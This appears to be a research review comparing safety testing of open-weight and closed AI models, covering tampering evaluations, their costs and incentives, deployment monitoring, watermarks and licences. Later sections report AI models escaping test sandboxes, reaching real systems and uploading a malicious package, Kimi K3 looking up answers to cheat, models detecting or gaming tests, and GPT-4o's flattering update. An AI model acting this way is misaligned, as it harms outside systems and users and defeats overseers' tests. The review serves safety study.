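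| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A whole section | No mention |
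| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a university group | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten documents mentions the other three measures: training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where copies and modified versions come from. The researchers also checked six image and video models, chosen because people often use them or related models to make deepfakes. Two of the six reports briefly mention choosing safer training data, and none mentions any of the other measures.

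Casper and colleagues recorded the length of each description but did not judge its quality. Some of the paragraphs about training data describe safety training done later, which is easier to undo than removing dangerous material from the data at the start.

### How much silence proves

A developer may have run a test and not published it. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean "not implemented", and offer three possible explanations for a missing mention: developers don't use these techniques, they use them without documenting them, or effective techniques do not exist yet.

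The more often developers leave their tests unreported, the less a developer's silence suggests that it did not test. Suppose half of all developers run tampering evaluations and 60% of those do not report them. Then 30% of all developers test without reporting it and 50% do not test, so the chance that a silent developer has tested is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 38%. If only 10% of those who test did not report it, the chance would be 5 ÷ (5 + 50), or 9%.

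Nobody has measured that share, although the interviews in *Between Rigor and Reality* suggest it may be high. But a developer with reassuring results has an obvious reason to publish them, as OpenAI did, so publishing nothing is some evidence that a developer either did not test or did not like the results.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cautions against using a model's release type (open or closed) to conclude that its developer invests too little in safety, because outsiders can observe much more about some models than about others.

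### What poor results prove

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. It refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

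SaferAI measured the model's safeguards, which doesn't show whether Z.ai had tested it. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still choose to release it with weak safeguards. Z.ai might have wanted GLM-5.2 to help defenders, some of whom complain that American models refuse their requests. It might also have thought refusals were pointless in a model that anyone can modify.

According to the same Next Web article, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. Writing a framework costs far less than running a test, so lack of money is a poor excuse for not having one. Z.ai has since helped write one with Concordia AI.

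Whitehead (2 December 2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ widely in how they behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The tracker is probably Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two measure how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards on chemical or biological weapons, and another measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks.

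Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break various models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, was the easiest of the 24 ranked models, with 11.4% succeeding. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, someone who tried 20 times would have a 91% chance of breaking the Nvidia model and a 6% chance of breaking the OpenAI model.

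Lack of money is unlikely to explain this, since Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world. Other possible causes are that the model is small or that Nvidia expects customers to add one of its NemoGuard filters. Safeguards also vary widely among wealthy closed labs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in FAR.AI's tests, while attackers could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

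The tracker is independent of the developers it ranks, but Gray Swan is a commercial AI security company (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), and evidence that models are easy to break is good for its business. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private, which stops developers from training on them but also makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

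### What a worst-case test would cost

Removing the refusals is the cheapest part. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to models, estimates that it takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives a figure of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a much larger model than most researchers work with. Vonk is a blogger summarising Anthropic's analysis, so the figure is second-hand and comes from a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer.

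Teaching a model new dangerous knowledge takes more computation. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took 34 processor-hours. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so the same attack on Llama 3.1 405B, which is 59 times larger, would take about 2,000 processor-hours, or $6,000 at $3 an hour.

A developer would want to try several attacks, run a realistic hacking test on the most dangerous version, and write biology questions that are not already online. A rough budget might look like this:

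| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering attacks | 40 attacks at $6,000 each | $240,000 |
| Hacking test on the most dangerous version | 410 attempts at $1,000 each | $410,000 |
| Biology questions | As much as the WMDP quiz and its datasets | $200,000 |
| Staff | Five specialists for three months, at $300,000 a year each | $375,000 |
| Total | | $1,225,000 |

The 410 attempts match the number in Anthropic's ExploitBench run on GLM-5.3. The $1,000 figure is the cost of each of that model's Firefox exploits, though an average attempt is probably cheaper. The salaries are a guess, and the budget leaves out trials in which novices try to carry out laboratory work with a model's help, which could cost much more. The budget also assumes fairly simple fine-tuning. A developer copying OpenAI's study would need a larger budget, because OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million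 worth of computing time. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

Even so, computing is a small expense for anyone who can train such a model. The 40 attacks would need well under 1% of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rest of the budget is harder for a small organisation to afford, because questions and specialists cost about the same whether the model is large or small. A non-profit with an income of $10 million would have to spend an eighth of it on testing one model.

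Better figures on how burdensome evaluations are would help regulators as well as developers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) asks researchers to document this burden along with how well their evaluations work. If two tests were equally effective, a regulator could then require the less burdensome one.

Time may matter more than money to a company with close rivals. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release. Chinese labs were publishing a strong new model every month that summer, so a developer that waited three weeks for a similar assessment could lose its lead. That is a real barrier, but one of incentives more than means, because the company could wait and prefers not to.

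### Income, staff and expertise

The best evidence that open developers are short of money comes from Mozilla, which reports that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. If closed models account for the rest, they earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of use:

(96% ÷ 2/3) ÷ (4% ÷ 1/3) = 12

Mozilla campaigns for investment in open AI, so it has a reason to stress the shortfall, but its account broadly fits Hedlin's report that start-ups publishing weights struggle to raise capital. A company that gives its model away cannot easily charge customers for testing it.

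However, the 4% figure is a poor guide to what the largest developers can afford. Google sells advertising, Nvidia sells chips, and Alibaba runs shops and data centres, so they can pay for safety tests out of other income, just as they pay for training. The figure is a much better explanation for a group like EleutherAI or a start-up whose only product is its model.

Staff shortages are also unevenly spread. Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all released guard models, which customers can use as filters, although none of the three mentions a tampering evaluation in the documents the researchers checked. These companies evidently employ people who can do safety research. Those people may not be able to judge a model's help with a virus, but they could fine-tune away its refusals and repeat the company's existing tests.

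Developers should find it easier to get expertise in hacking than in biological weapons. A company that trains a model to find security flaws, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, needs tasks to score its progress, so it already has much of what a capability test requires. Few developers have a comparable set of biology tasks or a commercial reason to write them. People who can write realistic ones are scarce, and the most useful questions are too dangerous to publish. Thinking Machines brought in outside testers for Inkling, which shows that a start-up can get specialist help, at least if it has enough money or the right contacts.

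Developers also lack adequate methods, a problem that money alone does not solve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls testing under malicious fine-tuning necessary for open-weight models but "currently uncommon in practice", and says nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. It cites both reviews described above, so it adds expert endorsement more than new evidence. A developer could reasonably give this gap as a reason for not running a perfect test, but it doesn't explain skipping an imperfect one, especially after a free toolkit became available in July 2025.

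### Rich and poor developers

Casper and colleagues' table gives only weak support to the idea that rich developers test more than poor ones, as they should if money determined who tests. OpenAI, the one developer with a published tampering evaluation, is rich, but so are Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Alibaba and LG, and none of them mentioned such an evaluation. Money may be necessary for a good test, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

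All five American companies in the table describe some effort to choose safer training data, but only one of the five Asian developers does. Wealth does not explain this difference well, because LG is a very large company and mentions no such effort. Publishing habits, customers or national rules could each explain it, but ten models are too few to tell which do.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared eight leading companies in 2025. Seven had released the weights of at least one model: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. None had given those models safeguards that resist tampering. This does not by itself show unwillingness, because no such safeguard added after training has yet held up well in independent tests. Failure to run tampering evaluations would be stronger evidence, since researchers with modest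 budgets have run them repeatedly.

A more serious objection is that rich companies may have skipped the test because they did not need it. Google and Alibaba kept their best models closed and published weaker ones. If a small Gemma model adds nothing to what people can already download, a million-dollar evaluation would be a waste. This is a fair defence of many releases, but it does not fully fit the facts. OpenAI also kept its best models closed, but it tested gpt-oss. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its frontier model, and its report on R1 mentions no tampering evaluation.

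Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Z.ai's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 did not mention tampering evaluations or staged release, and the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation, with help from what *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as vetted security partners. The company cannot have become much richer or better staffed in that time. Its reasons for testing had changed much more, because the new model was far better at hacking and Z.ai was about to publish it during a heated argument about whether such releases were too dangerous.

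This is a single case, and Z.ai did only part of what the critics ask for. Fasano and colleagues still judged that it had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI describes worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as a "necessary step" before an open-weight release. However, the GLM-5.3 model card reports no such test.

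The evidence therefore suggests that large companies publish so few of these tests mainly because they have little incentive to. For universities, non-profits and small start-ups, lack of means alone is enough to explain it. In biology, however, even some large companies may be unable to find enough suitable experts.

### What gives developers a reason to test

A developer pays for a worst-case test, but most of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have been attacked. If the result is bad, the developer also has to delay a product or publish embarrassing findings. Casper and colleagues therefore describe private incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models as limited. Some of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees complained that incentives for evaluation in general are limited too.

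Developers can also leave safety testing to others. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. This is true, and AISI's and CAISI's reports on Chinese models are good examples. But most outsiders can begin only after the release, too late to stop it. If every developer relies on the community to do the testing, an attacker may be the first to test a model thoroughly.

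Relying on outside testers is less convincing when developers do not make the testers' work easy. Casper and colleagues, citing research from 2024, report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against people who test safeguards in good faith. Some also put legal or technical obstacles in the testers' way. Offering a safe harbour takes a few days of a lawyer's time and no computing power, so lack of means is a very weak explanation for not offering one, though a company's lawyers may simply be cautious.

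Law could change how willing developers are to test their models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open weights, argues that legal mechanisms such as product liability create economic incentives that technical safeguards alone cannot. Its example is liability for companies that deploy modified models. These companies would have a reason to ask for test results before choosing a model, which would give developers a reason to supply them. Liability for the original developer, however, could discourage candid internal testing if the results could later be used as evidence in court.

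### How to tell the two explanations apart

The cleanest experiment would be for a foundation or government to offer 30 developers a free worst-case test, including specialists and computing time, and promise to keep the results confidential. If most developers accepted, lack of means would look like the main obstacle. If most declined, money could not be the reason, though some might distrust the testers. If they accepted but then refused to publish the results, fear of those results would be the most likely explanation.

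The EU's AI Act provides another test, though a less clean one. Its duty to evaluate generally starts at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and companies just above that threshold have much the same money and staff as those just below it. If only the companies above it start publishing tampering evaluations, the legal duty explains the difference. Some companies may deliberately keep a model just under the threshold, and some may test without publishing, which would make the comparison less reliable.

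Comparing how a company tests its open and closed models is also useful. Google has the same budget and evaluators for Gemma as for Gemini. If it tested a Gemma model less thoroughly than an equally capable Gemini model, a lack of staff could not explain the difference. However, companies that release both kinds of model have usually kept the stronger one closed, so equally capable pairs are uncommon.

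Internal records would be the most direct evidence, since they could show whether anyone proposed a worst-case test, what it would have cost, and whether a manager turned it down for lack of money, lack of time or fear of the results. Interviewers have not asked the teams behind GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen these questions. The Commission's AI Office may be the first outsider to learn the answers, because it can demand information from developers that fall under the Act.

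## What control of deployment gives closed labs, and what it does not

The developer of a closed model keeps learning about it after release because every request passes through its servers. A developer that publishes weights sees only the requests sent through its own app or API. Control of deployment therefore gives closed labs better evidence about how people use their models, and a way to correct mistakes. It helps much less with the problems of testing before release, and it makes independent testing harder.

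### What live traffic adds

Tests before release cover a tiny sample of the conversations people will have with a model. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such cases daily.

CAISI ran three workshops in 2025 on monitoring deployed AI systems and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may answer the same request differently each time.

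Live traffic also lets a developer check how well its tests predict real failures. If a test predicts that a safeguard will fail on one harmful request in 1,000, but the logs show that it fails on one in 50, people are using tricks that the test left out. The developer can add those tricks to the next test. Without logs, it might rely on the same misleading test for years.

But traffic is hard to use. Suppose the developer in the self-harm example has a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so staff would have to read, on average, more than 100 flagged conversations to find one harmful one.

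Participants in CAISI's workshops described other obstacles. Reading conversations can invade users' privacy, comprehensive monitoring is expensive, and logs contain little evidence of intent. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use its models, cannot establish for certain why someone made a request, since a question about a virus might come from a student or an attacker. Participants also said that many organisations do not check for breaches of their own terms of service.

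When another company builds a product on a closed lab's model, the lab may know little about the product's users unless that company monitors them and shares what it finds. Control of deployment makes monitoring possible, but a lab still has to pay for it and act on the results.

Some open-weight developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, also offer their models through an API, so they can watch that traffic for new tricks. The traffic is a biased sample, though, because someone planning a crime has a good reason to download the weights instead.

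A developer can also collect evidence from real use before it publishes the weights. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, describes "controlled deployments", in which a small percentage of users get a model before everyone else. Meta promises to include what it learns from these deployments in the risk report that accompanies a closed or open release. This is a sensible use of staged release, but it will mostly reveal accidents and casual misuse, because a patient attacker can wait until the weights are available to download.

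### How OpenAI reversed an update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the reversal followed widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By then, OpenAI routinely replaced the model for everyone. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that this version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

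In this case, OpenAI's control of deployment helped it mainly to fix the fault, and much less to find it. An open-weight developer could have received the same complaints, since users made them publicly, and could also have published a corrected model within three days. But it could not have made anyone switch, and some users would probably have kept the flattering version because they liked it.

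The same control had also spread the fault, because many ChatGPT users received the new version without choosing it. A clinic running a downloaded model would have kept its old version until it decided to switch, and could have tested the new one first. Central control is therefore a clear advantage when the latest version is safer than the previous one, which is usually but not always true.

### What open-weight developers have instead

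Hosting platforms provide the most accessible data. Hugging Face publishes download counts, and anyone can inspect the modified models uploaded there. But *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) warns that it is difficult to connect Hugging Face data to a model's real impact on research, and that no single organisation can collect data on all use of open models. Each count covers only the previous 30 days, so Miller et al. had to add up counts collected over most of 2024. Download counts help identify which models are spreading, but they are a poor guide to how many people use them or why. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, while an automated program may download the same model every night.

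A developer can learn more by **tracing derivatives**, the modified models that descend from its own. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. Researchers can use this similarity to identify a model's ancestry even if the uploader did not name the parent. Tse and colleagues also describe a proposal for a searchable atlas of public models. Z.ai could use such an atlas to estimate how many public versions of GLM-5.3 no longer refuse harmful requests, but the atlas would not cover versions that people keep private.

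A fingerprint can sometimes identify a model that runs on someone else's servers. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then sends that prompt to a service it suspects of using the model. If the service gives that answer, it is probably running a derivative of the model. The developer doesn't need access to the service's weights but must know which service to test, and further training can weaken the fingerprint.

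Watermarks help trace a model's output. One common method uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary in half at each word, then nudges the model towards one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 words from the favoured half, give or take 7. A text with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

The developer of a closed model can add the watermarking nudge on its own servers, where users cannot remove it, although they can still rewrite the text. Someone running downloaded weights can leave that step out. Researchers have tried training the watermark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning or editing the weights can strip it out. Even a watermark that survives shows only which model produced a text, not who asked for it or what they did with it. Still, Tse and colleagues are right that watermarks and fingerprints are worth having,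 because they make anonymous misuse harder.

According to Tse and colleagues, a May 2026 study by Xu, Ye and colleagues, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, found that modified copies of a model uploaded to hosting platforms do not reliably keep the original's use restrictions. Someone who downloads a copy that has been modified several times may never learn that the original developer prohibited using the model for surveillance, for example.

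*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a permissive licence gives everyone broad, unconditional rights to use, modify and redistribute a model, which leaves little legal room to restrict its use. The paper proposes strengthening model cards to inform users, use policies to set norms, and licences to create legal duties.

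Restrictive licences are hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. It also cites an argument that a developer cannot sue someone who received the model from another licensee. The paper nevertheless predicts that most companies will comply to avoid legal risk. As of December 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported no known case of a model developer going to court over responsible-use terms, even after clear misuse. A closed lab seldom needs to go to court because it can close the user's account.

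Finally, developers can rely on reports from users and investigators, which sometimes reveal serious misuse that no developer could observe directly. Casper and colleagues cite research, including work by the Internet Watch Foundation, which found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material, a finding that did not require any developer's logs.

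Reports work less well when the harm is slight and spread across many people. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to thousands of people, no single patient may notice. Participants in CAISI's workshops also complained that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. According to some of the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, people may not know they can report a problem.

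None of these methods lets a developer see as much as a closed lab can see of its own service. One workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Meta lists better monitoring after deployment among its research priorities, so even a company with its resources regards the methods as unfinished. All of the methods are weak against the most serious misuse, because the people a developer most needs to know about are the least likely to upload their modified model, keep its watermark or report what they have done.

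### Difficulties that both kinds of developer face

Models that recognise tests are a problem for everyone. A model might behave well because it has detected an evaluation, then behave differently in use. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that frontier models increasingly distinguish between tests and real deployment.

If a model could selectively change its test results, a developer could no longer tell before release whether it was safe. Meta treats this as a possible route to losing control of AI, so it tests whether models have this ability. Evaluators create a situation that encourages the model to change its results on certain benchmarks, then compare those scores with its scores on control tests. If the scores differ substantially, they investigate further. The test measures whether a model can change its results, but not whether it does so on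 its own initiative.

Closed labs have some help here because they can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. But Rao and colleagues cite warnings that a model might also behave better when it detects monitoring. Open weights help in a different way, by letting any researcher with enough hardware examine a model's internal workings while it takes a test, though neither approach is reliable yet.

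Weak benchmarks are another common problem. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science". It keeps some of its tests from the teams that train its models so that those teams do not train for the tests. Live traffic does not remove the need for good benchmarks. Rao and colleagues report that developers often have no reliable set of correct answers for judging what a model says in real use.

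Meta says that its standards apply to open, API and closed deployments, but the tests differ. For a closed deployment, its evaluators consider attackers who can only send prompts. If Meta plans to publish the weights or offer a fine-tuning API, they also consider attackers who can train the model further, and they estimate the worst case by training it in the dangerous subject themselves. Closed labs that let customers fine-tune therefore need tampering evaluations too. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of tampering attacked models through fine-tuning APIs. But these labs have a smaller problem, because they can inspect customers' training data and withdraw access.

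Meta will have to apply both sets of tests. In August 2026 it announced a renewed focus on open weights, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Its April framework requires an updated risk report when a model moves from closed to open release. Meta may have changed these rules since, because its notes on the later Muse Wonder models, collected in Releasebot's *Meta AI Updates & Release Notes*, refer to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

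### Test environments that leak

A hacking test can harm outsiders if the model gets out of its sandbox, the isolated computer system in which it is supposed to work. In the summer of 2026, models from several leading labs got out of theirs. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its cybersecurity evaluations and found that badly configured environments had given some Claude models access to the public internet. Models then entered real organisations' systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

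Anthropic gave a fuller account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Unlike a model that recognises a test, these models mistook real systems for part of one. A developer that tells its models less about a test, so that they behave naturally, has to be more certain that the sandbox is secure.

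Open-weight models can escape in the same way. On 6 August, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox during a hacking test (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, 2026). The model found that it could reach parts of the internet and used this access to look up answers on public sites, but it did not attack anyone.

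*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier Security and AISI disagree about the cause. Frontier Security's chief executive accepted that the sandbox had a flaw, but said Kimi K3's use of it showed that the model lacked guardrails found in other advanced models. The sandbox came with Inspect, a free testing tool from AISI. AISI rejected the company's account and said the testers had configured the tool badly. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

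Both sides could be partly right, since a sandbox can be insecure and a model can be too prone to cheating. But the evidence that Kimi K3 behaved worse than other models is weak. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and some of their models did more damage than Kimi K3. Showing that Kimi K3 was unusually reckless would require testing several models in the same faulty sandbox and counting how many used the flaw.

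The incident suggests a difficulty for small developers, open or closed, which are likely to depend on free tools and default settings. Anthropic's review did not depend on control of deployment, because it used test records, and any developer can keep records of the tests it commissions. Moonshot could not keep records of tests that strangers run on downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

### What openness gives testers

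Researchers can do more with a model when they have its weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models. They found 258 papers that needed the weights, or 242 without double counting, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models.

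The researchers identified eight ways of using a model in research. Five require the weights: continuing a model's general training, compressing it, combining it with other models, measuring how it performs on particular hardware, and altering it in other ways. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly require the weights because closed models' APIs offer only limited versions. The last, prompting, works on both open and closed models and was almost the only use found in studies of closed models.

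These counts do not show how common each use is, because Miller and colleagues deliberately selected papers that needed the weights. The study also covers research in general, not just safety evaluation. Its conclusion still fits the research on tampering. Che, Qi, O'Brien and their colleagues all modified models directly, which an outsider could not have done with a model available only through prompts.

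The second advantage is that a published file stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat a test on identical weights years later. Developers of closed models retire old versions, and Miller and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can then replicate findings based on them. Closed models also change while in service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. For example, the GPT-4o that people used on 26 April 2025 was noticeably different from the one an outsider could have tested two days earlier.

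Openness also lets more people test a model without asking permission. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly available products. Outsiders who want deeper access usually must negotiate individual contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in better access. However, METR's experience with OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss supports their account.

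The larger a published model is, the fewer people can test it. Most of the models in CSET's study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in that range. Nearly 90% of the papers that needed weights had authors at academic institutions, and few university groups could fine-tune a model of Kimi K3's size.

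Evaluators also can't learn everything they need from weights alone. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private, and the team without the data failed. Weights also don't show how a company decided that a model was safe, or how it uses more powerful models internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine these matters firsthand. A closed lab that gave auditors this access could be easier to hold to account than a developer that published the weights and little else.

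### Which difficulties are specific and which are shared

The marks in this table are approximate because some developers of open-weight models also run an API and some closed labs let customers fine-tune their models.

| Difficulty | Who has it | How the position differs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use the model | Specific to open weights | A closed lab can log use of its own service. An open-weight developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines. |
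| Correcting a fault after release | Specific to open weights | A closed lab can replace the model for everyone. Users of downloaded weights decide for themselves. |
| Tracing modified versions | Specific to open weights | Developers can trace many public versions but not private ones. |
| Enforcing terms of use | Specific to open weights | A closed lab can suspend an account. An open-weight developer may have to go to court. |
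| Testing what a modified model can do | Mostly specific to open weights | Closed labs face a smaller version of this problem if they offer fine-tuning. |
| Giving outsiders enough access | Specific to closed models | Outsiders need the lab's permission for more than prompting. Published weights remove that obstacle after release. |
| Repeating earlier tests | Specific to closed models | Labs change and retire their models, while a published file stays the same. |
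| Models that recognise tests | Shared | Closed labs can compare tests with live traffic. Outsiders can examine the internal workings of open-weight models. |
| Weak benchmarks | Shared | Live traffic helps closed labs to improve their tests, but often comes without correct answers. |
| Unsafe test environments | Shared | Models of both kinds have reached the internet during tests. |
| Cost and shortage of specialists | Shared | Small developers have the most trouble, whichever way they release their models. |
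| Checking training data and internal decisions | Shared | Publishing weights reveals neither. |
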